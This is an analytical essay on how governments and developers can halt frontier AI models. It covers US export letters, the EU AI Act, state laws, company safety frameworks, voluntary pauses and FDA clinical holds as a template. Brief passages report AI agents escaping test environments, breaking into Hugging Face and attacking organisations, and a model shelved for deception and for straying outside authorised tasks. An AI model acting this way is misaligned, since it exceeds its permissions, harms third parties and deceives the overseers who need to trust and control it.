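The Bureau of Industry and Security normally restricts an export by publishing a rule that describes the item and the destinations, and every exporter has to follow it. The bureau can also use an is-informed letter to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for a stated activity. The requirement takes effect as soon as the company receives the letter, and the bureau does not have to consult the public first.

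Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes how the department had already used such letters fairly regularly to stop American firms from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The department keeps the letters confidential, and a broader public rule often follows. The public could read the letter to Anthropic only because Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

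Under the licence requirement, Anthropic could apply for individual licences through the bureau's online portal, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. That procedure suits a manufacturer with one shipment and a known buyer. Anthropic had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, so the requirement worked as a suspension, though it was not formally a ban. The letter had no end date and would stay in force until the bureau sent another one. Ignoring it would have exposed the company to civil and criminal penalties.

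Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One was section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Its examples of interim controls include informing a company that it needs a licence, which helps the government. But the section applies to technologies that officials have identified through an interagency process with a period for public comment. A court would want to know whether frontier models had gone through that process.

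The other ground was section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, the detailed rules under the Act. It lets the bureau require a licence only when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will be diverted from its intended recipient to military intelligence work or organisations in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported abilities give the government some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. The firm finds it unprecedented to go from that concern to a worldwide rule. The letter required a licence for a Canadian nurse using Fable 5 to plan a rota as well as for a Russian intelligence officer.

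Section 744.22 alone therefore can't easily support an order this broad, and the government would have to rely on section 4817 for most of it.

### Whether remote access is an export

Both grounds assume that letting someone use a model counts as exporting it or as releasing it to a foreign person, which the regulations treat similarly. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's home country. The rule excludes lawful permanent residents, so it covers somewhat fewer people than Anthropic's phrase "any foreign national" suggests.

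How export law applies then depends on what the company has released. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the model's weights, its answers and access to the running model. The weights fit export law best, because whoever has them has the technology itself. But users of a hosted model never receive the weights, so a control on weights would not affect ordinary customers. It would apply to foreign employees who handle the weights, possibly including the researchers best able to repair the safeguards.

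The government could instead argue that the model's answers are the export. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and instructions for building certain hacking tools might qualify. Users clearly do receive the answers, which supports this argument. But Lutnick's letter named the two models without specifying any controlled item that their answers would help someone build, and most answers have nothing to do with controlled items.

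The order restricted access, and the department's own past statements suggest that export controls don't cover access. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that using software remotely over the cloud is not an export when the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that the industry has relied on those opinions and that they were still on the bureau's website at the end of June. In a 2016 rule, the bureau added that merely potential access to technology is not a release. The House seems to have read the law the same way. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access under export controls, and the bill would have had little purpose if they already covered it.

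The government's best reply is probably about distillation, in which someone puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains a new model on the answers. A user who can copy much of a model this way has arguably received more than a service, and Anthropic itself has warned about Chinese laboratories doing it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers by comparing models to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from a finished program, known as object code, to the source code that programmers wrote. The regulations still exclude object code from the deemed export rule. If sharing a program doesn't count as releasing its source code, even though an engineer could laboriously reconstruct it, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chat session count as releasing the model.

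Lawyers disagree about whether the order overreached. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless sets out the case for it: export controls have always covered intangible technology, and if a jailbreak might give foreigners dangerous abilities, a cautious official stops the transfer first and argues about the technical merits later. Rozenshtein, who wrote before the letter became public, called the legal framework at least plausible on its face. But although the need for speed explains why officials acted before they had all the facts, it doesn't bring remote access within the statute.

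Harvard Law Review also considers whether the Treasury's sanctions powers would have been a better basis for the order, since the Treasury has already used them to restrict some cloud services to Russia. It concludes that they would have been an even weaker basis, because Congress has barred their use against "informational materials" and the Treasury has no close equivalent of the is-informed letter.

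No court settled these questions before the controls ended. Anthropic cooperated instead of suing, although one of its customers did sue. The department therefore lifted the controls without giving up its claim to the power to impose them, and other developers have to plan for the possibility that it will use that power again.

A second order might not shut a model down worldwide. The June order did so only because Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones. According to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026), Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the dispute so that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. A developer that can separate the two groups could obey an identical order and keep serving Americans. Export control would then reserve the model for Americans, which is a poor remedy if the model is dangerous no matter who uses it. Export control also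 wouldn't help much with published weights, because the regulations exempt software that its maker has already distributed widely.

### A request backed by a fine: Article 93 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has a power written for general-purpose models. Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, the European Commission "may request" that a provider take steps to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability on the market, or withdraw or recall it. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on these models since 2 August 2026.

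Every measure the Commission requests must be "necessary and appropriate". Before requesting measures to reduce a risk, the Commission must also have evaluated the model and found a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk in the Union. The clause on restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model does not include this extra test, even though these are the most drastic measures in the article. General principles of EU law would still require the Commission to act proportionately.

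Before requesting anything, the Commission's AI Office can choose to open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments during the dialogue to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. This lets a developer propose a narrower remedy than withdrawal, such as a stronger filter, before officials settle on one, whereas Anthropic got an equivalent chance only after its models were offline.

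Although the Act calls these "requests", a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to carry out a requested measure faces a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in yearly sales, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. A recital to the Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces, describes providers' obligations as "enforceable" through requests of this kind.

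An Article 93 request should be classed with legal orders, even though it is called a request, because a statute authorizes it, the provider can be penalized for refusing, and the provider has procedural rights. A developer that withdrew a model under Article 93 could say that it acted at the government's request. OpenAI described its limited preview of GPT-5.6 the same way, although officials had cited no law. The public can therefore learn almost nothing from that phrase about whether a developer had a choice.

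An American company that defies an export order issued through an is-informed letter risks criminal prosecution, whereas Article 101 provides for a fine. A rich developer could in principle keep its model on the European market for a while and contest the penalty. A European withdrawal would also be easier to confine, because it concerns the model's availability in the Union and not each user's citizenship. The developer could block the service in Europe and leave it running elsewhere. Users with virtual private networks would get through, but the developer would not have to shut down worldwide to avoid breaking the law by accident.

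The Commission has not yet announced a withdrawal request to OpenAI or Anthropic, the two companies it is now examining. Euronews revealed in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the Commission had asked both companies in October for information about incidents in which their AI agents escaped from test environments. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude had attacked three organisations. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

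These cases may show how early the Commission can step in. The AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing, but people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such failures. If it doesn't, the Commission could act against a model on the European market but would struggle to stop a developer from testing or using a dangerous one internally, where some of the most serious risks may first appear.

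### California, New York, the UK and China

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, doesn't give officials the power to halt a release. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If they don't, the attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that releases a model its own framework commits it to hold back could therefore face a penalty, but only after the release. The attorney general also has less to enforce if the framework contains few commitments.

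New York's legislature went further in June 2025, passing a version of the RAISE Act that prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped this prohibition and moved the law towards California's approach of published frameworks and incident reports. The amended law sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like SB 53, it creates no official who can order a developer to delay a model.

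The UK has no statute on frontier models, and its AI Security Institute cannot block a release. British export law has something like an is-informed letter, which lets the government notify an exporter that an item needs a licence because of its possible use in weapons of mass destruction. If ministers tried to use this power against a hosted model, they would face the same question about whether remote access is an export. The main frontier developers are also American companies that serve British users largely from abroad.

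In China, state control comes before launch. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the public have had to undergo a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China if their service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, they wait for the regulator to accept the filing before they launch. The regulator can therefore delay a model by leaving the filing pending, without issuing an order or giving a reason that anyone could contest. The assessment focuses heavily on political and other prohibited content, and the rules do not cover models that companies keep for internal use.

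## What the published safety frameworks say about outside requests

Governments have few legal powers to stop a model, so the outcome often depends on how the developer responds to a request. A safety framework is the natural place to set out that response in advance. Anthropic and OpenAI, which both received halt requests in June 2026, have three safety frameworks between them, and none includes a procedure for handling such requests. The closest provisions cover evidence of danger, notice to governments and the companies' own decisions to wait.

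### Six questions about a halt request

The table covers Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026), the main text of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published on 28 May to explain how it meets Californian and European law. Where a document has no provision on a point, the table quotes the closest related clause, if there is one.

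| Question | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives a halt request? | No provision | No provision | No provision. Staff may learn of an incident through "notification from regulators or the press" |
| Who decides? | No provision. On the company's own assessments, "The CEO and RSO will make the ultimate determination" | No provision. On internal advice, "OpenAI Leadership can approve or reject these recommendations" | No provision. Refers readers to the Preparedness Framework |
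| Does a non-binding request count? | No provision | No provision | No provision |
| What if the company disagrees? | No provision | No provision | No provision |
| What does the company disclose? | No provision. In its risk reports, "the existence of each redaction" | No provision. For major deployments, "our reasoning for the deployment decision" | No provision. Reports incidents to authorities "within the required deadlines" |
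| What allows release to resume? | No provision. Some of the company's own delays last until there is "a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained" | No provision. The company's own test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | No provision. The company's own test is whether added measures "sufficiently minimize risk" |

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework took effect a week after the company restored public access to Fable 5. Anthropic lists five changes in it, including changes to the threshold for automated research and the redaction of reports, but none concerns government orders or requests. A week is a short time to write policy in response to an emergency, but Anthropic was already revising the document and had an opportunity to address the subject.

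Where the table has gaps, outsiders have no published commitment against which to check a company's response to a government request. The companies may well have private procedures. OpenAI, for instance, has an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which its published framework describes only in outline.

Other large developers have tied their promises to their own findings. In their 2025 frameworks, Microsoft promised to pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate, and Meta promised to stop developing a model that reached its "critical" risk level. Amazon's framework that year promised not to deploy a model above its risk thresholds without suitable safeguards. xAI planned to shut a system down temporarily if running it would materially and unjustifiably raise the chance of a catastrophe. Google DeepMind aimed to share information with government authorities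 if a model posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, but this leaves the decision to stop with the company.

### When officials report a danger

If officials told OpenAI that someone had found a way past a model's safeguards, much as they told Anthropic in June, the company would treat the report as a possible safety incident under its Frontier Governance Framework. It would treat an alert from its own monitoring or a complaint from a user the same way. Staff would decide whether the incident was real, how severe it was and which internal teams needed to know. A response team would then look for the cause, contain the problem if necessary and work on a longer-term fix. Finally, the company would check whether a law or voluntary commitment required it to report the incident to an authority.

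The Preparedness Framework adds a review of the safeguards. If OpenAI finds "reasonable evidence" that they are not working as expected, it will check the information and reconsider whether they are sufficient. The Safety Advisory Group can recommend more testing, stronger safeguards or different release conditions. It tries to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", so it would presumably prefer a tighter filter to a withdrawal. If the remaining risk still exceeds what OpenAI considers acceptable, the Frontier Governance Framework rules out deployment until further measures reduce that risk.

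A government can therefore start a serious process by supplying evidence, but a request only to wait gives the response team nothing to investigate. Neither document sets a deadline for answering officials or specifies whether the model should keep running in the meantime. A procedure that begins by looking for a root cause would not have helped Anthropic much with the 90-minute deadline it reportedly faced in June.

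A company may also be unable to examine the evidence behind a request if that evidence is classified. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework anticipates this problem for nuclear and radiological weapons. If a model could help someone build one, the framework provides for OpenAI to heighten its safeguards and consider further action "in consultation with appropriate US government actors", with allowance for the handling of classified information. The cybersecurity category has no equivalent, although both requests in June 2026 were about cyber capability and the government's cyber benchmarks are classified. OpenAI could extend the existing nuclear clause to cyber capability.

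Anthropic's policy has no comparable incident procedure. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves deployment decisions and settles questions about how to interpret the policy, so a halt request would probably reach that person and the chief executive, but no clause assigns it to them. The company's 2024 plans for handling jailbreaks, which it called non-binding, are closer to an incident procedure. Anthropic intended to patch a new bypass quickly, adjust the model's prompting if no patch was ready, and refer difficult cases to human reviewers. All of these measures address the problem while the model stays in service, whereas officials in June wanted Fable 5 taken out of service first.

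### Duties to share and duties to stop

Developers have made several promises to show their models to governments, but these promises do not commit them to delay or pause a model. Three days after President Trump signed the June executive order, Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* that OpenAI would comply with the order's voluntary review. The company thereby agreed to give officials access, but not to withhold a model if they disliked the results. Legal duties to notify do not require a pause either. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but the state office that receives the report cannot order the developer to do anything about the model.

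Anthropic also lets outside reviewers criticise its reasoning in public. Every three to six months, the company publishes a risk report on the dangers of its models and its case for continuing. A reviewer receives a nearly complete version within a week of the board receiving it, and has 30 days to publish comments on the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions. The reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the reviewer. But the company can deploy the model whatever the reviewer concludes, even before the review is finished.

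Outside review is compulsory if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it, or if a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that a reader would need to judge the overall risk. A model counts as highly capable once it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. This can happen if the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress, plausibly due in large part to automation. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in its amended S-1, a filing required before a public share offering, that it had met this threshold based on what it expected from future models. A heavily redacted report on such models would now require an outside reviewer.

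The redaction rules might also help readers detect a secret order. Anthropic may remove material from a public risk report to comply with export controls or national security restrictions, but since July it has had to disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to give a brief reason. If officials forbade the company to discuss a restriction that the report would otherwise have covered, readers would at least see that something was missing. They might have to wait months for the report, and the reason could be too general to be much help.

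### Clauses about competitors

Asking one company to halt gives its competitors time to catch up or get ahead, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks both have clauses that adjust their commitments based on what competitors do.

Anthropic's main worry is that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic therefore promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or until it loses the lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, it will wait until its own protections are as good as theirs.

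These promises don't cover what seems to be the most likely situation, where several companies are close together and at least one has weak protections. Anthropic may choose to delay in that case, but it has not committed to doing so. This is also when a government would most want to be able to ask for a delay.

OpenAI's clause deals with safeguards rather than delay. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm the facts rigorously and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to satisfy regulators, has no such clause.

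Neither company's clause explicitly permits it to refuse a halt request because a competitor is going ahead. Anthropic's reasoning would support such an objection, though, and the objection would be fair if officials held back only one developer over a capability that others already sold. The same reasoning supports a halt that applies to every developer. Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties, possibly national regulators, eventually decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. The company thus accepts in principle that outsiders may judge its models, but its policy has no arrangement for outsiders who want to do so now.

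### Anthropic's pause commitment, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic made a much firmer promise in its first policy, of September 2023, which defined capability levels and the safeguards each would need. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 2.0, in October 2024, made the thresholds and safeguards more flexible but kept the commitment not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards.

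Version 3.0 replaced this on 24 February 2026. It separates the plans Anthropic expects to carry out regardless of what others do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic said it could not commit to following alone. The old promise was about the absolute level of risk from Anthropic's models. Under the new policy, the company can consider how much risk other developers would create anyway, and it firmly promises to delay only in the two situations described above.

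Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset people. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, acknowledged the move but argued that the earlier policy had never been as binding as it seemed. Anthropic could always revise it, and the text had warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This is a reasonable point about the wording, but publicly withdrawing a promise damages a company's credibility, and under version 3.0 Anthropic can go ahead in most situations without having to do so.

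After readers asked for clarification, version 3.1 added on 2 April that Anthropic remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this is appropriate. Anthropic said the addition clarified what was already true. Version 3.4 goes slightly further and says the company "would strongly consider" a pause to improve safety even where no commitment requires one.

Anthropic can agree to a government's halt request without breaking its current policy, because it has reserved the freedom to pause for any reason. But an official who believes that a model has crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards can, in most circumstances, now only ask Anthropic to use its discretion, whereas under the 2023 policy the official could have asked it to keep its promise.

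### Delays the companies chose for themselves

Both companies have used that discretion since June. Their own delays make a useful comparison with the ones that governments requested or ordered.

| Delay | Who decided | Published reason | Length | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited preview of GPT-5.6, June 2026 | OpenAI, at the White House's request | Officials wanted assurance about safeguards | 13 days | None published |
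| Suspension of Fable 5, June 2026 | Anthropic, to obey a Commerce Department order | Risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | 19 days | None in the order |
| Pause in OpenAI's training, August 2026 | OpenAI | Time to strengthen monitoring, alignment and security | Two weeks for most affected training, with no end date for the largest run | Tested safeguards and more evidence of alignment |
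| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI | Poor results in alignment tests | Planned October release cancelled | None published beyond the company's own standards |
| Delay to Anthropic's next training run, November 2026 | Anthropic | Time to improve security and alignment | At least six weeks | January at the earliest |

The August pause is the best documented. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes it to the incident in which the company's models broke into Hugging Face and to early evidence that its Astra model might have reached the Critical cyber threshold. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It also reviewed its research workloads one by one and let each resume only when it met new security requirements. On 18 August, many had still not resumed.

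OpenAI adopted a rule for smaller stops at the same time. When its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule shows that a frontier company can specify who must respond to a warning, how quickly, and what happens if they remain unsure. OpenAI has published no equivalent rule for warnings from a government.

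The pause also shows how much a company controls the conditions it sets for itself. The Preparedness Framework halts development of a Critical model until OpenAI has safeguards that it specifies and judges adequate. The company had expected to update the framework before any model reached this level, but on 18 August, eleven days after deciding that Astra might have reached it, OpenAI still described the update as future work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, and the company released the model soon afterwards with stronger safeguards. Nobody outside OpenAI had to agree that its conditions for resuming were met, though its decisions may have been sound.

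OpenAI went on to hold back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, quoted OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and more difficulty staying within authorised tasks. On 28 September, the day the news broke, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The shelving is good evidence that a company will sometimes give up a planned release because of its own tests, without any reported request from an official.

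Anthropic delayed a model at an earlier stage, before pretraining, which is the first and largest stage of training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay that also proposed legislation for frontier developers, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company would put off pretraining its next model until January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and smaller-scale research continued. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. If that is right, a company that delays one training run by six weeks loses time without slowing the underlying progress very much, and governments should not expect much more from a short delay they request.

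On the whole, the companies explained their own delays better than officials explained the June restrictions, partly because a company can describe its tests more freely than a government can describe intelligence. Companies also have an incentive to explain their delays, since announcing caution is good publicity. Neither company has promised to disclose halt requests from officials, so a delay presented as voluntary could have begun with one. Nothing suggests that this happened in the three later cases, but the published frameworks would not have required the companies to disclose it.

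### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, might have supplied what the frameworks lack. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The list does not include Microsoft and Amazon, which also publish safety frameworks.

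The original commitments had no dates. In early December the companies agreed a timetable with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. Under the timetable, reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee that will review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the timetable sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

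None of these commitments covers halting a model, so a company could meet every deadline and still have no procedure for handling such a request from the White House. The Accord does, however, create some of the roles needed to run one. A safety monitoring team could receive requests and assess the evidence, an independent board committee could review a decision to refuse, and an auditor could check afterwards whether the company had followed its own rules. The companies could write these duties into the standards due in January, which would be simpler than negotiating a new agreement.

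Anthropic plans to commission a yearly outside review of whether it has kept the main procedural commitments in its policy. The policy contains no commitment on requests to halt a model, so a reviewer could find full compliance even in a year when the government had taken two of the company's models offline.

### When a published promise becomes enforceable

The early frameworks were voluntary, and a company mainly risked embarrassment if it broke its own. Since January 2026, SB 53 has let California's attorney general seek a penalty when a large developer breaks a commitment in its own framework. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. New York's amended RAISE Act takes a similar approach. In the European Union, OpenAI's Irish subsidiary is responsible for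 complying with the code of practice, and the Frontier Governance Framework is designed to meet the code's requirements.

A commitment is enforceable only while it remains in the developer's framework. Under SB 53, a developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it does not need anyone's approval. It could therefore lawfully remove a commitment it found inconvenient, though it would still be answerable for what it did while the commitment was in force.

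OpenAI could add a commitment to its Frontier Governance Framework to publish, within seven days, any government request to delay a model. If it then kept a request quiet for a month, California could seek a penalty. The company's lawyers would probably insist on an exception for cases where the law forbids publication, such as a classified order. That exception would not cover an official's informal request for silence, so complying with one would break a commitment that state law enforces. A developer worried about offending Washington might welcome having that reason to refuse.

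Enforceability also gives companies a reason to promise less. OpenAI designed its Frontier Governance Framework to meet "baseline legal requirements" and uses its Preparedness Framework for practices that may go further. In the first document, which is legally required, OpenAI qualifies many of its statements. For example, it "may solicit" outside expertise and will conduct some assessments "as appropriate". Anthropic likewise deals with SB 53's definitions in separate compliance documents. It calls the goals in its safety roadmap "public goals" and says explicitly that they are not hard commitments.

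The law is only part of the explanation. Anthropic explained version 3.0 by the behaviour of competitors, and OpenAI was writing cautious qualifications before SB 53 existed. The law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk may also cover documents outside the official framework, so moving a promise elsewhere does not remove every legal risk. But lawyers reviewing a new clause on halt requests will ask what happens if the company cannot keep to it, and leaving it out is often safest. The maximum penalty is tiny for a company with billions in revenue, and an investigation, with its demands for internal records, might worry the company more.

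Promises about procedure are more realistic than promises about outcomes, because a company cannot know whether it will agree with officials about a model that does not yet exist. It can be fairly sure it can log a request, assign it to a named officer and publish a notice.

### Whether the silence is a defect

The frameworks can be defended as they are, since a company has to obey a valid legal order whether or not its framework mentions one. Anthropic took two models offline within hours in June, though no clause in its framework required it to. The frameworks are meant to record how a company judges severe risks and what it will do about them. Anthropic states that its policy is not meant to address every obligation it faces and that separate documents will cover regulatory requirements that go beyond the policy. Keeping the two apart makes some sense, because if government approval became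 part of a framework, a company might start to treat a lack of objection from officials as evidence that a model was safe.

This defence holds for the duty to obey an order, but the company must still decide how to respond. Anthropic had to choose how to comply when it could not tell foreign users from American ones, what to tell customers, and whether to go to court. The framework gives no guidance on these choices. Such choices would differ from one order to the next, however, and a company could reasonably leave them to its lawyers.

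The defence is much weaker for non-binding requests, because no law requires a particular response and so legal compliance can't justify the developer's decision. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers, although neither a statute nor its own risk assessment required so tight a limit. Someone at the company decided to accept the request after weighing the government's concerns, the interests of users and perhaps the fear of retaliation. The Preparedness Framework describes how leaders should weigh the risk of severe harm, but it includes no way to record that a decision rested on something else.

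The existing rules arguably cover government requests already, since leaders make the final decision on release and may take such a request into account. OpenAI's promise to publish its reasoning for major deployments lends this view some support, and the company did say in June that it was acting at the government's request. But it may summarise or redact that reasoning, and the rule applies only when a model is deployed. It would not require a company to explain why it abandoned a model at officials' urging.

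The frameworks' silence on non-binding requests is a real but limited defect. Promising to comply would be a mistake, because it would turn every request into an order and give officials the licensing power that the June executive order disclaimed. Promising to refuse anything short of a legal order would also be unwise, since officials may be right about the danger and an informal request may be the fastest way to act on it. Without making either promise, the frameworks could name a person who receives requests at any hour, identify who may accept them, and commit the company to keeping a written record of the reasons. Anthropic and the administration still disagree about whether officials could reach Dario Amodei on 12 June. A published contact and a call log would have made that dispute easy to resolve.

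## Clinical holds: how the US drug regulator stops a trial

AI developers' safety frameworks include no procedure for when a government wants a model stopped, but US drug regulation has had a procedure for stopping trials since 1987. A clinical hold is an order by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a drug trial may not start or must stop, in whole or in part. The rules, in sections 312.40 to 312.48 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, cover who may issue a hold, on what grounds, how soon the FDA must explain it and how the trial can resume.

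### Thirty days to object

A company or researcher that wants to test a new drug on people, known as the sponsor, first sends the FDA an investigational new drug application. It contains results from animal studies, manufacturing details, and a plan for the trial. The sponsor doesn't need explicit approval and may start the trial 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the FDA imposes a hold. The FDA can also allow an earlier start.

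FDA reviewers sometimes use the full 30 days they have. On 2 September 2020, PharmaCyte Biotech applied to run a pancreatic cancer trial, and on 2 October it announced that the FDA had put the trial on hold (Landenberger, 2020, *Study in a box*).

FDA staff can also comment on an application, ask for more data or suggest changes at any time. Under section 312.41 these communications are "solely advisory" unless a hold order comes with them, so the sponsor doesn't have to change anything. A sponsor may still follow the advice because the same officials could impose a hold. But it can tell a request from an order, which OpenAI could not easily do in June 2026.

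### Full and partial holds

A complete hold stops all clinical work under an application. A partial hold stops only some of it, such as one trial, one dose or the enrolment of new patients. The FDA's *The Use of Clinical Holds Following Clinical Investigator Misconduct* (2004) also describes holds on a single study site, which let the agency deal with one investigator's misconduct without stopping the trial elsewhere.

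If the FDA puts a trial on hold before it starts, nobody may receive the drug during the hold. If the trial is already under way, the sponsor may not give the drug to new participants, and current patients should stop taking it unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety. This exception matters because stopping a treatment suddenly can be more dangerous than continuing it.

A trial of the cancer drug lorigerlimab shows how a partial hold works. The drug's developer, MacroGenics, paused enrolment after serious safety events in four patients, including one death related to the treatment, and told the FDA. The agency then imposed a partial hold. CancerNetwork's *FDA Issues Partial Clinical Hold on Lorigerlimab Trial in Gynecologic Cancers* reported that the trial could not enrol new patients but that existing patients could keep receiving the drug.

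### The permitted grounds

The FDA may hold a Phase 1 trial, the first and usually smallest stage of human testing, if it finds any of the following:

- Participants face "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury".
- The investigators running the trial lack the training and experience to do so.
- The investigator brochure, the document that tells those investigators about the drug, is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete.
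- The application lacks the information needed to assess the risks to participants.
- The trial concerns a life-threatening disease that affects both sexes, but it excludes men or women who could have children because the drug might harm their fertility or their offspring.

The last ground has exceptions, for example when another trial is already open to the excluded group.

All these grounds also apply to Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials, which test whether a drug works and usually involve more people. The FDA may hold these later trials for one further reason, that the plan is "clearly deficient in design to meet its stated objectives". A large trial with this flaw exposes many people to risk without producing a useful result.

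The fourth ground is probably the most important because it puts the burden on the sponsor. Officials only have to show that the sponsor has not supplied enough information to judge whether the drug is dangerous. FDA's *IND Application Procedures* gives typical reasons for a hold. Animal data may not support the planned dose, or the sponsor may not have identified the drug's impurities well enough to assess their hazards. The sponsor may also plan to dose every participant at the same time when the product could cause an unpredictable acute reaction, a problem it can fix by spacing out the doses.

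Officials have much more discretion over trials that lack adequate controls. They can put such a trial on hold if it is drawing patients away from a better-designed one, if another available drug has shown a better balance of benefit and risk, or if the FDA's commissioner decides that the trial would not be in the public interest, which the regulation doesn't define. For an ordinary controlled trial, officials have to identify a specific defect in the trial or its paperwork.

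### From the first discussion to the FDA's answer

When reviewers find a problem that could justify a hold, they must try to resolve it with the sponsor before issuing one, unless patients face immediate and serious risk.

If the discussion fails, the FDA can impose the hold by telephone, by another rapid means or in writing. The order must identify the affected studies and briefly explain the reason. It comes from, or on behalf of, the director of the division that reviews that type of drug, so the sponsor knows which official is responsible. The director must then send a written explanation as soon as possible and within 30 days.

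To end the hold, the sponsor normally answers every deficiency in the hold order, in what is called a complete response, and asks in writing for the hold to be lifted. The FDA must reply in writing within 30 calendar days, stating whether it will lift or keep the hold and why. Congress set this deadline in the Modernization Act of 1997, and the FDA added it to the regulation the following year.

The deadline applies only if the response is complete. An older edition of the *Manual of Standard Operating Procedures and Policies* for the FDA's biologics centre told staff to review partial responses "as resources permit". A sponsor that has answered four of five points may therefore gain little by sending those answers early.

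The main deadlines have different consequences when they pass.

| Who must act | Time limit | What happens if the time runs out |
|---|---|---|
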